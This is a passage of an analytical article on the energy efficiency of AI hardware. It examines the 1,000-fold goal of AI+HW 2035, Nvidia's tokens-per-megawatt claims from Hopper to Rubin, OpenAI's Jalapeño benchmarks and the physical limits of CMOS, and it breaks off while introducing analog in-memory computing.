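The U.S. Department of Energy's *Basic Research Needs in Energy-Efficient Computing for Science* (2026) also looks two decades ahead. It came out of a September 2024 workshop whose participants chose five research priorities, beginning with the co-design of energy-efficient hardware.

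### Intelligence per joule

*AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) sets a goal of a 1,000-fold gain in the efficiency of AI training and inference within ten years. The paper grew out of a workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), and its authors include employees of Nvidia, Google, AMD, OpenAI, IBM and SK Hynix.

AI+HW 2035 measures efficiency as "intelligence per joule", meaning useful capability, insight or task performance per unit of energy. If a new model answers the same questions equally well with a tenth of the operations, FLOP per joule doesn't change, but the user's electricity bill for those answers falls by about 90%. Intelligence per joule includes such gains, which account for much of the progress in AI.

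The 1,000-fold goal is hard to interpret because intelligence has no unit. If a model's score on a test rises from 80% to 90% for the same energy, the score has risen by an eighth but the errors have halved, and the definition does not specify which of these is the gain. A factor of 1,000 has a clear meaning only if the task and the quality of the answers stay fixed, in which case the measure is just energy per task. AI+HW 2035 recommends tracking the energy used per answer, but it does not specify a task or a starting year's result for the 1,000-fold goal.

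### How the 1,000 divides

The authors do divide the total, in a short answer near the end of the paper. They expect about 10-fold from algorithms and models, 20-fold from better silicon and better use of it, and 5-fold from whole systems:

10 × 20 × 5 = 1,000

Over ten years, these factors amount to annual gains of 26%, 35% and 17%. The silicon share looks modest next to the 1,000-fold goal, since 35% a year is slightly below the recent trend for leading chips, even before counting better utilization.

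Elsewhere in the paper, the authors define success in ten years as a gain of more than 100-fold in "end-to-end energy efficiency". The two figures can be reconciled if the smaller one leaves out gains from the models, because silicon and systems alone give 20 × 5 = 100. The authors don't make this connection, and the paper may instead combine the views of different groups at the workshop.

Higher utilization could supply a good part of the silicon gain. According to Chen and colleagues, deployed systems often run at only 5% to 20% utilization, and they want at least 60%, sustained across whole clusters. The same chips would then do 3 to 12 times as much work. The energy saving would be smaller, because idle chips also draw power. If a chip drew 30% of its full power when idle, and the rest in proportion to its load, the move to 60% would cut the energy per unit of work by a factor of 1.8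 to 5.6. The chips themselves would then have to improve 4- to 11-fold over the decade, or at most 27% a year.

AI+HW 2035 gives no source for the 5% to 20%, and does not say whether it is the share of peak speed a chip reaches or the share of time it is busy. The range is lower than the 20% to 70% of peak that Epoch AI estimated for training, so it probably describes inference or mixed fleets. The distinction matters because better scheduling can fill idle hours, but a chip waiting for its memory needs more bandwidth or more users to serve at once.

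The factor of 10 for models has less support. AI+HW 2035 says models 10 to 100 times smaller could be equally capable "with a focus on selected application domains". It suggests removing unneeded parameters, storing the rest in fewer bits, and distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a large one). Because legal restrictions now hinder distillation, it also proposes that governments sponsor large "teacher" models whose licenses allow it. A small model that matches a large one at reading medical scans would save a hospital money, but it would not make the large model cheaper to train or run for other tasks. The 1,000-fold total may also count shorter number formats twice, under models and under silicon, as AMD's 100-fold estimate may have done.

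### Whether the timetable holds

Chen and colleagues predict 100-fold gains in five years with "high confidence" and 1,000-fold gains in six to ten years with "moderate confidence". Steady progress towards 1,000-fold over ten years would produce only a 32-fold gain after five. The 100-fold prediction, in which they have more confidence, therefore requires faster progress than that, about 150% a year.

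The list of technologies in AI+HW 2035 makes this harder to explain. For the next two to five years, the paper forecasts accelerators designed for short number formats and for skipping zeros, more memory bandwidth, chips assembled from smaller pieces, better compilers, and small models that run on users' devices. For six to ten years from now, it forecasts optical links and processors, wide use of computing in memory, dense three-dimensional chips, and materials beyond CMOS, today's standard transistor technology. The more radical hardware would therefore arrive after the first 100-fold gain.

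Gopalakrishnan, one of the co-authors, has publicly doubted two of the usual sources of near-term gains, shorter number formats and newer manufacturing processes. In *The 1000X Play for 2035?*, a set of slides from the same NSF workshop, Gopalakrishnan credits much of the past decade's progress to shorter formats. The benefit was roughly quadratic, so halving the number of bits made arithmetic about four times as efficient, and going from 16 bits to 4 could yield a factor of 16. Chips now work with 8 or 4 bits, sometimes fewer, and Gopalakrishnan sees "not much room left" outside niche cases. The slides also forecast little or no improvement in density, cost, performance or energy from manufacturing generations below 2 nanometers.

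Gopalakrishnan is chief technology officer of EnCharge AI, which develops the analog in-memory chips that the slides offer as the way forward, so the company benefits from pessimism about the alternatives. But the point about number formats agrees with what William Dally of Nvidia, which has the opposite commercial interest, told the National Academies. Koomey (2026) partly supports the point about transistors, reporting in *What's next for computing?* that data through 2025 show that Moore's law, the doubling of transistors per chip every two years, is slowing. However, Koomey's published graph shows transistor counts for CPUs and does not directly measure the energy used by AI accelerators.

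IBM's recent work suggests that Gopalakrishnan goes somewhat too far on transistors. Shilov (2026) reports in *IBM goes sub-1nm, develops 0.7nm-class technology* that the company's new process is up to 70% more energy-efficient than its 2-nanometer class. That is a real improvement but less than a doubling, and a 1,000-fold gain would take about 13 such steps.

EnCharge's alternative also has limits. The slides give 150 trillion 8-bit operations per joule for a demonstrated chip, but the figure covers only the circuits that multiply and add. Chen and colleagues want a 1,000-fold gain for training as well as inference, whereas EnCharge is aiming at inference on personal computers and in machines such as robots, and the slides list analog training as work for the next ten years.

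A 100-fold gain in five years is still possible by the paper's measure. If models improved by their full 10-fold and systems by their full 5-fold by 2031, silicon and its utilization would have to contribute only a factor of two, which might come from keeping chips busier, without better transistors. But the forecast would then depend mainly on ten years of progress in models and systems happening in five. The paper gives little reason to expect a 100-fold gain from hardware alone by 2031.

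### Who would benefit, and who has promised anything

The authors hope that cheaper AI will spread beyond the largest companies. They expect much of the work to move from data centers to specialized models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, running in cars, robots and consumer devices. They also expect efficiency gains to reach every country with a capable industry, which would make electricity the constraint. They warn that a rival state with more electricity could run ten times as much inference as the United States on equally efficient hardware, and they predict a US power shortage within five years.

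The paper is an even weaker commitment than EES2, because it presents the views of individual researchers, whose signatures don't commit their employers to the 1,000-fold goal. The authors ask for a national initiative led by the NSF, with DOE, the defense research agency DARPA and the National Institutes of Health, and for long-term research institutes and shared test equipment, but they don't specify amounts of money in their list of requests. They urge companies to publish data on utilization and efficiency, but they appoint nobody to check the total. Their strongest proposal, which they make only briefly, is that governments set energy-efficiency targets for the computing they buy. An agency that did so would have to choose a test and a baseline, and a supplier that missed the target could lose the sale.

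## Nvidia's reported gains from Hopper to Rubin, and what other measurements show

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI accelerators, reports efficiency as inference throughput per megawatt, which is equivalent to tokens per joule. The figure therefore depends on memory, networking and software as well as arithmetic.

Nvidia's comparisons cover three generations of GPU: Hopper (the H100, from 2022), Blackwell (2024) and Rubin (2026). Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in eight-chip servers (the B200, or the B300 with the improved Blackwell Ultra chip) and in 72-chip racks (the GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72). The Vera Rubin NVL72 is the same kind of rack with Rubin chips.

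| New system | Old system | Gain per megawatt | Model and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 rack | Hopper | up to 50-fold | DeepSeek-R1, fast responses |
| GB300 rack | Hopper | up to 25-fold | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| GB300 rack | Hopper | up to 20-fold | GLM 5.1 |
| GB300 rack | Hopper | up to 10-fold | Kimi K2.6 |
| GB300 rack | Hopper | up to 15-fold | DeepSeek V4 Pro, recorded coding-agent sessions |
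| Rubin rack | Blackwell | up to 10-fold | Kimi K2, 32,000 tokens in and 8,000 out |
| Rubin rack | GB300 rack | up to 30-fold | DeepSeek V4 Pro, recorded coding-agent sessions |

Eassa reported the 50-fold figure for Nvidia in February 2026, along with a 35-fold fall in cost per token, in *New SemiAnalysis InferenceX Data Shows NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Delivers up to 50x*. Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* gives the tenfold figure for Rubin. The company added the three newer models in *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* and the coding agents in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*. Every figure is a maximum, and the maxima may occur at different response speeds, so multiplying them does not give the gain from Hopper to Rubin.

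Nvidia also reports a millionfold gain in inference throughput per megawatt across six generations, which would average about 16-fold for each of the five steps between them. The millionfold gain is far larger than the 1,250-fold gain that Nvidia's William Dally reported for AI hardware between 2012 and 2024. If the two series start at about the same time, newer chips, larger systems and better software would have to account for the remaining factor of 800.

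### What the chips' ratings explain

Nvidia rates the Blackwell Ultra chip in a GB300 rack at about 2.5 quadrillion operations per second at 16 bits, 5 quadrillion at 8 bits and 15 quadrillion at 4 bits, with a power rating of 1,400 watts. For Rubin, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, give 17.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and 900 to 1,150 watts for each of the two dies in a package. Dividing speed by power gives:

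| Chip | 16-bit (trillion FLOP per joule) | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory reads (billion bytes per joule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 | 2.8 | none | 5 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.7 | 6 |
| Rubin | – | – | 15–19 | 10–12 |

At a fixed number format, the step from the H100 to Blackwell Ultra brings a gain of less than 1.3-fold. Moving from 8 bits to 4 raises it to 3.8-fold. A headline of 50 therefore leaves a factor of 13 that the arithmetic ratings don't explain:

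50 ≈ 1.26 (same format) × 3.0 (shorter numbers) × 13 (everything else)

The gap is wider when a model is generating its answer, because memory bandwidth then limits its speed. Blackwell Ultra reads about 1.2 times as many bytes per joule as the H100, and 4-bit parameters take up half the bytes of 8-bit ones. Together these give a factor of 2.4, which leaves a factor of 21 unexplained.

### How a fourfold gain becomes 50-fold

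Nvidia took its 50-fold figure from InferenceX, a public benchmark run by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm tests each system in many configurations and plots total output against response speed, measured in tokens per second per user. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports enough of these results to show where the rest of the gain comes from.

At the response speed most favorable to it, a GB300 chip using 4-bit numbers produced 100 times as many tokens as an H100 using 8-bit numbers. The GB300's power rating is twice as high, so the gain per watt was about 50-fold. When both chips used 8-bit numbers, the largest gain per chip was 65-fold, so the 4-bit format contributed a factor of about 1.5, half of what the arithmetic ratings suggest.

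Fast links between more chips matter for DeepSeek-R1 because it is a mixture-of-experts model, with most of its 671 billion parameters in small sub-networks called experts. Each layer has 256 experts to choose from, and the model uses 8 of them for any one token. Each chip holds 32 experts per layer when eight chips share a copy of the model, but only 4 when 64 chips share it. Those 4 experts process tokens from the users of all 64 chips, so each parameter the chip reads from memory serves eight times as many tokens. Holding fewer experts also frees memory for more conversations.

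The drawback is heavy traffic, because the chips must exchange tokens at every such layer. In a Blackwell rack, links that carry 900 billion bytes per second from each chip join 72 chips. Hopper servers have fast links only among eight chips, and beyond that they use a data-center network that typically carries 50 to 100 billion. Patel and colleagues' results for the B200, in eight-chip servers, and the GB200, in racks, nearly isolate the effect of this difference, since both use the same Blackwell die. At 60 tokens per second per user, each chip in the rack produced almost three times as much as a chip in the smaller servers. At 130 tokens per second, the rack had nearly no advantage, because so few users shared the system that eight chips could handle the work.

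Serving many users in one large batch saves on memory reads, but each user waits longer for the next token. This trade-off exists on any hardware. Patel and colleagues estimate that running DeepSeek-R1 on B200 servers costs about $0.56 per million output tokens at 50 tokens per second per user and around $4, or about seven times as much, at 125.

Software can reduce this trade-off. With multi-token prediction, extra parts of the model predict several tokens ahead and the full model checks them in one pass, so it can produce more than one token each time it reads its parameters. In one configuration, this cut the cost of DeepSeek-R1 from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens, and at 150 tokens per second per user on a GB300 rack, it cut the cost 21-fold. Another technique uses one group of chips to process prompts and another to generate answers, so that long prompts don't interrupt answers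 in progress.

AMD's *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* (2026) objects that Nvidia compared Blackwell using 4-bit numbers and multi-token prediction with Hopper using 8-bit numbers. The objection is fair for the number format, because Hopper's hardware does not support 4-bit numbers. It matters less for multi-token prediction, because Patel and colleagues found their 100-fold gap against H100s that also used it.

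The remaining cause is the choice of response speed. If T(s) is the number of tokens per joule that a system produces at speed s, the reported gain is:

G(s) = T_new(s) ÷ T_old(s)

Near its top speed, the old system can serve only a few users at once, so T_old becomes very small and G very large. Patel and colleagues found that Blackwell racks produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as Hopper at 40 tokens per second per user, and up to 65 times as many at 116. Typical providers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, served DeepSeek-R1 at about 35 tokens per second per user. On this evidence, the choice of speed alone can change the gain almost sevenfold, although NVIDIA calls performance per watt "a metric that can't be gamed". High speeds are useful, particularly for coding agents, which have to complete many steps in sequence.

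### Rubin against current and year-old software

The cloud company CoreWeave published the first measurements of Rubin in July 2026. On DeepSeek-R1, its Rubin rack produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, pointed out that the GB200 result came from 2025 and that the tenfold gap appeared at about 150 tokens per second per user. They compared CoreWeave's figures with SemiAnalysis' own July 2026 results for Blackwell:

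| Tokens per second per user | Rubin against GB200 with 2025 software | Rubin against GB300 with July 2026 software |
|---|---|---|
| Low speeds | under 3-fold | about 2-fold |
| 150 | about 10-fold | between 2- and 4-fold |
| 200 | about 6-fold | about 4-fold |
| 300 | GB200 cannot reach it | 5.4-fold |

The 2025 baseline is partly justified because Rubin's software is also young and will improve. But a company choosing between the two racks today would run current software on both. The twofold gain at ordinary speeds is close to what the ratings imply. For each joule, Rubin performs 1.4 to 1.8 times as many 4-bit operations as Blackwell Ultra and reads about twice as many bytes. The 5.4-fold gain occurs at a speed that the GB300 can barely reach.

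CoreWeave tested a pre-production rack. Ibarra and colleagues had not verified the numbers themselves, and they assumed the same cooling overhead for both generations. NVIDIA says a facility with Blackwell racks uses 1.25 units of power for each unit that reaches the computers, compared with 1.1 for Rubin racks. Operators who build for Rubin's warmer cooling water could therefore gain another 14% in performance per watt of facility power.

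The gain per dollar is smaller because Rubin costs more. Ibarra and colleagues estimate the full cost of owning and running a Rubin chip at $3.57 an hour, compared with $2.36 for a GB300 and $1.84 for a GB200. They find that a token costs about 1.5 times as much on a GB200 as on Rubin, at speeds of up to 100 tokens per second per user.

Nvidia's later 30-fold figure comes from its own measurements on recorded coding sessions. The measurements were still awaiting review by SemiAnalysis when Nvidia published them in August. The ratings account for at most a factor of about two, so the remaining factor of at least about 15 must come from software, system design and the choice of response speed.

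### Measurements of capacity, software and energy

In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Jason Li combined the institute's Inference Performance Index with chip sales and estimated that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold per year, while raw 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Most of the growth in capacity could come from buying more chips. The ratio of the two rates gives the efficiency gain, a rise of about 1.8-fold in inference per unit of 8-bit compute. If 8-bit operations per joule improved by 26% to 40% in the same year, as in Epoch AI's historical trends, inference per joule rose by a factor of 2.2 to 2.5. This is fast progress, but far less than 50-fold.

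Some of the progress needs no new hardware. The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Energy Improvements Over Time* (2026), from a group that measures the energy use of AI models, introduces a study that holds the model and hardware fixed and tracks a year of software changes. Results from InferenceX show large gains from software. Eassa credits it with up to a fivefold improvement on the GB200 in four months, at fast response speeds. Patel and colleagues found that the B200's throughput with one open-source serving program doubled at some speeds between October 2025 and early 2026.

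Over the same months, the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory, gained nothing in one of their tests because its software was already close to the hardware's limits. Software gains of this size seem to come mainly in the first year or two of a chip's life, or when a new model appears. NVIDIA reports, for example, up to a fivefold gain on DeepSeek V4 in a single month. An early comparison between two chips can therefore misleadingly favor whichever chip programmers have worked on more.

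SemiAnalysis measures throughput but estimates power. It divides tokens per second by the power a data center must set aside for each chip, including the chip's share of cooling and other equipment. This is the right divisor for an operator with a fixed grid connection, but the result equals tokens per joule only if the machines draw all that power.

*Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) measured the energy used for inference on H100 and B200 chips and found that it varied 3- to 5-fold depending on how fully the GPU was used. Shorter number formats did not always save energy or time. Spreading a model over more GPUs sometimes reduced total energy, because the extra memory allowed larger batches.

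The tests are also becoming more realistic. Until August 2026, InferenceX used single requests of fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a test that replays recorded sessions of the coding agent Claude Code, starting from a collection of 393. In the runs with DeepSeek V4, the median request contained 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. Most of the input repeats earlier parts of the session, so performance depends heavily on whether a system can store and retrieve that text, and less on a chip's arithmetic speed than in the older tests.

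### OpenAI's comparison of its own chip with Nvidia's

OpenAI published results for Jalapeño, an inference chip that it developed with Broadcom, in August 2026. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares it with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 on three open-weight models (models whose parameters are public), using InferenceX with single requests of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. OpenAI divided throughput by each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño:

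| Model | Nvidia chip | Jalapeño's gain at peak throughput | Gain at the Nvidia chip's fastest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 1.9-fold | 54-fold |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GB300 | 1.7-fold | 104-fold |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 1.5-fold | 56-fold |

The comparison between Jalapeño and the GB300 on DeepSeek-R1 shows most clearly how response speed affects a headline gain. At their peaks, Jalapeño handled 19,641 tokens per second per kilowatt and the GB300 handled 11,781, counting input and output together. At 169 tokens per second per user, the GB300's fastest response speed, Jalapeño handled 12,258 and the GB300 only 118. Jalapeño's gain over the GB300 therefore rose from 1.7-fold to 104-fold with the same chips, model and number format.

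At peak throughput, the gains are close to what the ratings suggest. Shan and colleagues say the next version of Jalapeño will perform about 19 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, making it roughly 25% more efficient than the version OpenAI tested. That puts the tested chip at about 15 trillion, or 1.4 times the GB300's figure. Its advantage in memory is larger, since at the 15.4 trillion bytes per second that Shan and colleagues list, it can read 22 billion bytes per joule, nearly four times as many as the GB300. They attribute its strength at high speeds to a design that keeps data near the circuits that use it and avoids fixed delays.

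OpenAI supplied the numbers for this comparison, although SemiAnalysis watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory. Neither chip used multi-token prediction in the main results, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* reports that the peak lead shrinks to about 1.5-fold against a GB300 that uses it. The article also reports that the gaps narrow when OpenAI counts all the power a facility needs, 1.18 kilowatts per Jalapeño and 2.55 per GB300. However, those two figures would slightly widen the peak lead on DeepSeek-R1, to 1.8-fold.

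Rubin is the fairer comparison for Jalapeño, since both chips use the newest type of high-bandwidth memory. Shan and colleagues find that Jalapeño produces more tokens per megawatt than CoreWeave's Rubin rack and about as many per dollar, even though only Rubin used multi-token prediction. They had no results for Jalapeño on long agent sessions. OpenAI designed the chip for inference, not for training new models, and has no plans to offer it to others, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Other companies can benefit only if OpenAI passes on lower costs.

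### What a different user would gain

For a large operator running other models, Nvidia's own figures put the gain from Hopper to Blackwell well below 50-fold. The maximum gains on the three newer models range from 10-fold to 25-fold. Part of these gains reflects a lack of software work for the older chips. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* notes that Hopper does badly on that model because nobody has written the specialized code it needs, whereas DeepSeek-R1 had years of such work. An operator willing to write that code could close some of the gap without buying new chips.

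A smaller installation loses the benefit of the rack, though this may not matter at low load. In SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, serving DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens per second per user costs $1.41 per million tokens on eight-chip B300 servers and $2.10 on a GB300 rack. For another model, MiniMax M3, Quilici and colleagues also found eight-chip servers cheaper per token than racks. They found the older H200 competitive with the B200 per dollar on DeepSeek V4 when few sessions ran at once. An owner of H200s with light traffic would therefore have little financial reason to replace them.

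The energy saving in such cases is also modest. IntuitionLabs, which collects published energy estimates, gives a median reduction of 35% for the B200 compared with the H100 at the same response time, or a gain of about 1.5-fold. This figure is second-hand, but it is much closer to the ratings than the headline figures are. How busy the machines are may matter more, since *Where Do the Joules Go?* found 3- to 5-fold differences in energy use from utilization alone. *Energy Use of AI Inference* argues that many public estimates are too high because they miss the efficiency of large deployments.

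A large operator who serves a mixture-of-experts model from full racks at ordinary speeds can therefore reasonably expect about a tenfold gain from Hopper to Blackwell, and about a twofold gain from Blackwell to Rubin. With eight-chip servers, the gain from Hopper to Blackwell is more likely to be 1.5-fold to 3-fold. The upper figure is the tenfold gain without the rack's threefold advantage. Someone who runs a small model on a single chip gets no benefit from links between chips, and gains mainly from faster memory and, if the model stays accurate enough with them, numbers stored in fewer bits.

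## How much room is left in silicon, and the chips meant to go beyond it

Nvidia's chips have become more efficient only slowly when compared in the same number format. Nvidia rates the Rubin GPU at 4 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second. At 1,800 to 2,300 watts, the chip performs 1.7 to 2.2 trillion operations per joule, or 1.2 to 1.6 times as many as the H100, which came out four years earlier. Shorter number formats have little left to offer, so further gains in the efficiency of arithmetic depend on how little energy transistors and their wires can use.

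### Landauer's principle

The lowest conceivable figure comes from a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. It sets a minimum on the heat a computer releases when it erases one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. Ordinary logic erases bits constantly. An AND gate, for example, turns two input bits into one output bit, and an output of 0 could have come from any of three different inputs. At room temperature (300 kelvins), the minimum is:

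1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules

One joule would therefore cover about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes about ten erasures per 8-bit operation. That gives 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, around three million times the paper's figure for current chips.

Transistors cannot work reliably near this bound, because random thermal motion would keep flipping their bits. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, put the practical floor for ordinary logic at about 100 kT per switch, or 0.4 attojoules (an attojoule is 10^-18 joules). In their simulations, a state-of-the-art transistor uses 30 to 50 attojoules, so the transistor by itself could improve about 100-fold before noise became a problem.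 Neural networks tolerate some errors, so an inference chip might operate below that floor.

### From one switch to one operation

An operation takes many switches, and each switch also has to charge a wire. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, combined the two costs to estimate how many 4-bit operations per joule CMOS could ever perform:

energy per operation = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)

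The first term is the energy of switching transistors and the second is the energy of charging wires. For each quantity, Ho and colleagues chose a range of values that a chip might reach at the limit:

| Quantity | Range at the limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per transistor switch | 0.03 to 1 attojoule | Landauer's bound plus a margin for reliability |
| N, switches (and wires) per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A bare 4-bit multiplier, up to one with control circuits |
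| C, capacitance per meter of wire | 20 to 200 picofarads | Today's value, down to a tenth of it |
| L, length of wire per switch | 12.5 to 190 nanometers | Five times the spacing of transistor gates |
| V, voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | About 0.7 volts today |

Ho and colleagues base their range for N on a published circuit with 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders. It needs 368 transistors, which they round down to 300 to allow for a tighter design. Only about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in a typical cycle, which gives the lower end of 30. The upper end assumes that all 300 switch and that control circuits add ten times as many. An overhead of this size seems realistic, judging by the H100, which has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per cycle. Perhaps a third of those serve 16-bit arithmetic, which is still roughly ten times the 4,800 or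 so that a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

The wire figures are more speculative. Capacitance per meter has not improved meaningfully for one or two decades, and the industry's roadmap projects no change in the next 15 years, so a tenfold reduction is optimistic. The same roadmap projects that gate spacing will fall from 48 nanometers to 38 by 2037, whereas the low end of the range for L is based on a spacing of 2.5 nanometers. Transistors could in theory switch at 0.036 volts, but leakage makes such low voltages wasteful, and one analysis of a multiplier found that the circuit used the least energy at about 0.2 volts.

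Leakage is the current that flows through a transistor when it is off. If the H100's 80 billion transistors were the older, flat type, they would leak 520 watts, most of the chip's rated power. Ho and colleagues calculate that FinFETs, in which the channel is a raised fin with the gate on three sides, cut this to about 0.01 watts, so their model leaves out leakage.

The logarithmic midpoints of the ranges are 0.17 attojoules for a switch and 0.19 for its wire. With 300 switches per operation, this comes to about 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew values at random from all the ranges many times, and their average was lower, at 4.7 × 10^15, because the larger of the two energies dominates whenever they differ. The energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so they divide by 16 to get 2.9 × 10^14 for 16-bit operations, which is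 207 times the H100's rating.

The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in each direction, which gives the 50- to 1,000-fold range in Ho and colleagues' summary. That range covers only one standard deviation on each side, so even if the model were right, the true limit would have about a one-in-three chance of falling outside it.

### The room above a current chip

The same estimate can be set against Rubin:

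| Format | Estimated limit (trillion operations per joule) | Rubin's rating | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 290 | 1.7–2.2 | 130- to 170-fold |
| 8-bit | 1,200 | 7.6–9.7 | 120- to 155-fold |
| 4-bit | 4,700 | 15–19 | 240- to 310-fold |

There appears to be more room at 4 bits because Rubin runs only twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8, while the square rule predicts a fourfold speedup. Some of this extra room may not exist. Control circuits and memory traffic don't shrink with the square of the number of bits, so the rule probably overstates the possible gains from the shortest formats.

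If efficiency kept rising by 40% a year, as it has for leading chips, it would reach these limits in 14 to 17 years. Under the central estimate, a 100-fold gain in arithmetic is possible but a 1,000-fold gain is not, which is one reason the roadmaps with 1,000-fold goals also rely on packaging, software and new kinds of chip. At the pessimistic end of the range, where the limit is a factor of five lower, the efficiency of 16-bit arithmetic could rise only about 30-fold, which would take ten years at the same rate.

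Such a limit would also set a minimum price for computing. Ho and colleagues estimated that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and used about $3,000 worth of electricity over five years. If efficiency had stopped improving then, even free hardware would have cut the total cost only elevenfold. The limit would still allow enormous training runs. Chips at the central estimate, supplied with as much energy as the world used in 2021, could perform about 10^35 operations in a year, ten billion times what GPT-4 took to train.

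### The case for a tenfold limit

Michael Frank of Sandia National Laboratories and Alexander Edwards of the University of Texas at Dallas see much less room. In their 2023 slides, *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, they conclude that conventional CMOS is only about a factor of ten from its limit. The industry's roadmap leaves a twofold improvement, and they think engineers might get another fourfold by lowering the voltage before thermal noise starts to interfere. Because the roadmap increases transistor density faster than efficiency, a GPU of the same area that fully used all its transistors would have to dissipate 5,600 watts instead of 700.

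The two estimates differ most in the energy used by a single logic step. Frank and Edwards estimate that, at the end of the roadmap, a logic node (a gate with its wiring and the gates it drives) would use 240 attojoules, or 40 at a reduced voltage of 0.245 volts. The midpoints of Ho and colleagues' ranges add up to 0.36 attojoules for a switch and its wire, less than a hundredth of even the lower figure.

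Part of this gap comes from overhead. Frank and Edwards find that a node uses 30 to 40 times as much energy as the transistor channels inside it, because a gate also has to charge stray capacitance, wires and the inputs of several other gates. Ho and colleagues count only one short wire per switch. They also assume transistors can shrink to a few nanometers, while Frank and Edwards take their dimensions from the roadmap, on which shrinking has nearly stopped. Frank and Edwards's estimate in effect describes what manufacturers plan to build by 2037, while Ho and colleagues' describes what physics might eventually allow.

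The estimates also measure different things. Frank and Edwards count energy per logic step, but a chip can also become more efficient by taking fewer steps per operation. In their history of supercomputers, efficiency rose about 41,600-fold between Sandia's ASCI Red of 1997 and Oak Ridge's Frontier of 2022, and they attribute a factor of 200 to devices and 208 to architecture. If AI chips could remove all of the tenfold transistor overhead that Ho and colleagues found in the H100, and each logic step used an eighth to a twelfth as much energy, efficiency would rise 80- to 120-fold. This is an upper limit, because every real chip needs control circuits.

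The Sandia slides are preliminary, and they make the case for reversible computing, which Frank's group develops and which looks more attractive if ordinary CMOS has little room left to improve. But the twofold figure comes from the industry's own roadmap. For the energy of a logic step over the next decade, a tenfold improvement seems a better guide than a 200-fold one, which depends on transistors and wires that nobody has planned to make.

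Some estimates are much larger. *Maps for Energy Efficiency in Computing* (Shankar, 2023) lists headroom of up to 100 million-fold for microelectronic systems. Shankar measures from the thermodynamic limit and includes the energy that memory, routing and communication add to that used by the transistors.

### Memory, links and the arithmetic of partial gains

Ho and colleagues' limit leaves out most of that added energy, since they consider only the wires inside an arithmetic unit. Their list of typical costs in current chips shows how much this matters:

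| Task | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation | 0.15 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 0.6 |
| Reading one bit from external memory | 5 |
| Sending one bit off the chip | 1–10 |

Reading a 16-bit number from memory takes 80 picojoules, enough energy for about 530 operations. If arithmetic reached the estimated limit while memory stayed the same, the same read would use as much energy as 23,000 operations. A chip would then have to use each number that many times to keep memory below half of its energy use. A chip that generates text for a few users reuses each number far fewer times.

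The share of energy that goes to arithmetic varies with the task. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates it for individual requests by multiplying the number of bits a model reads and writes by the energy per bit of high-bandwidth memory, then adjusting the result to match measurements. The basic step of AI arithmetic is the multiply-accumulate, a multiplication followed by an addition. For AI accelerators, Mamaluy and colleagues put the energy per multiply-accumulate at 0.1 to 5 picojoules for the logic and 10 to 100 picojoules for the whole system. The system figures are well above the H100's rated 1.4 picojoules, so they fit machines running far below their peak.

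The rest of a system limits what a better part can achieve, just as the rest of a data center limits a better chip. If the part accounts for a share f of the energy and becomes s times cheaper, then:

total gain = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

| Share of energy improved | Part becomes 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37-fold | 1.42-fold | 1.43-fold |
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold |
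| 90% | 5.3-fold | 9.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 99% | 9.2-fold | 50-fold | 100-fold |

If arithmetic takes 30% of a system's energy, cutting that energy 100-fold makes the whole system only 1.4 times as efficient. A 100-fold gain overall requires large savings on at least 99% of the energy. Most proposed alternatives to ordinary digital chips have been tested only on the part they improve.

### Analog computing inside memory, and computing with light

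An analog in-memory chip does arithmetic in the cells that store the model's parameters. In one common design, each cell holds a parameter as an electrical conductance. When the chip applies a voltage to a cell, the resulting current equals the voltage times the conductance, by Ohm's law, so the cell performs a multiplication. The currents from a column of cells then add up in a shared wire. A column can do hundreds of multiply-accumulates at once without fetching parameters from separate memory.

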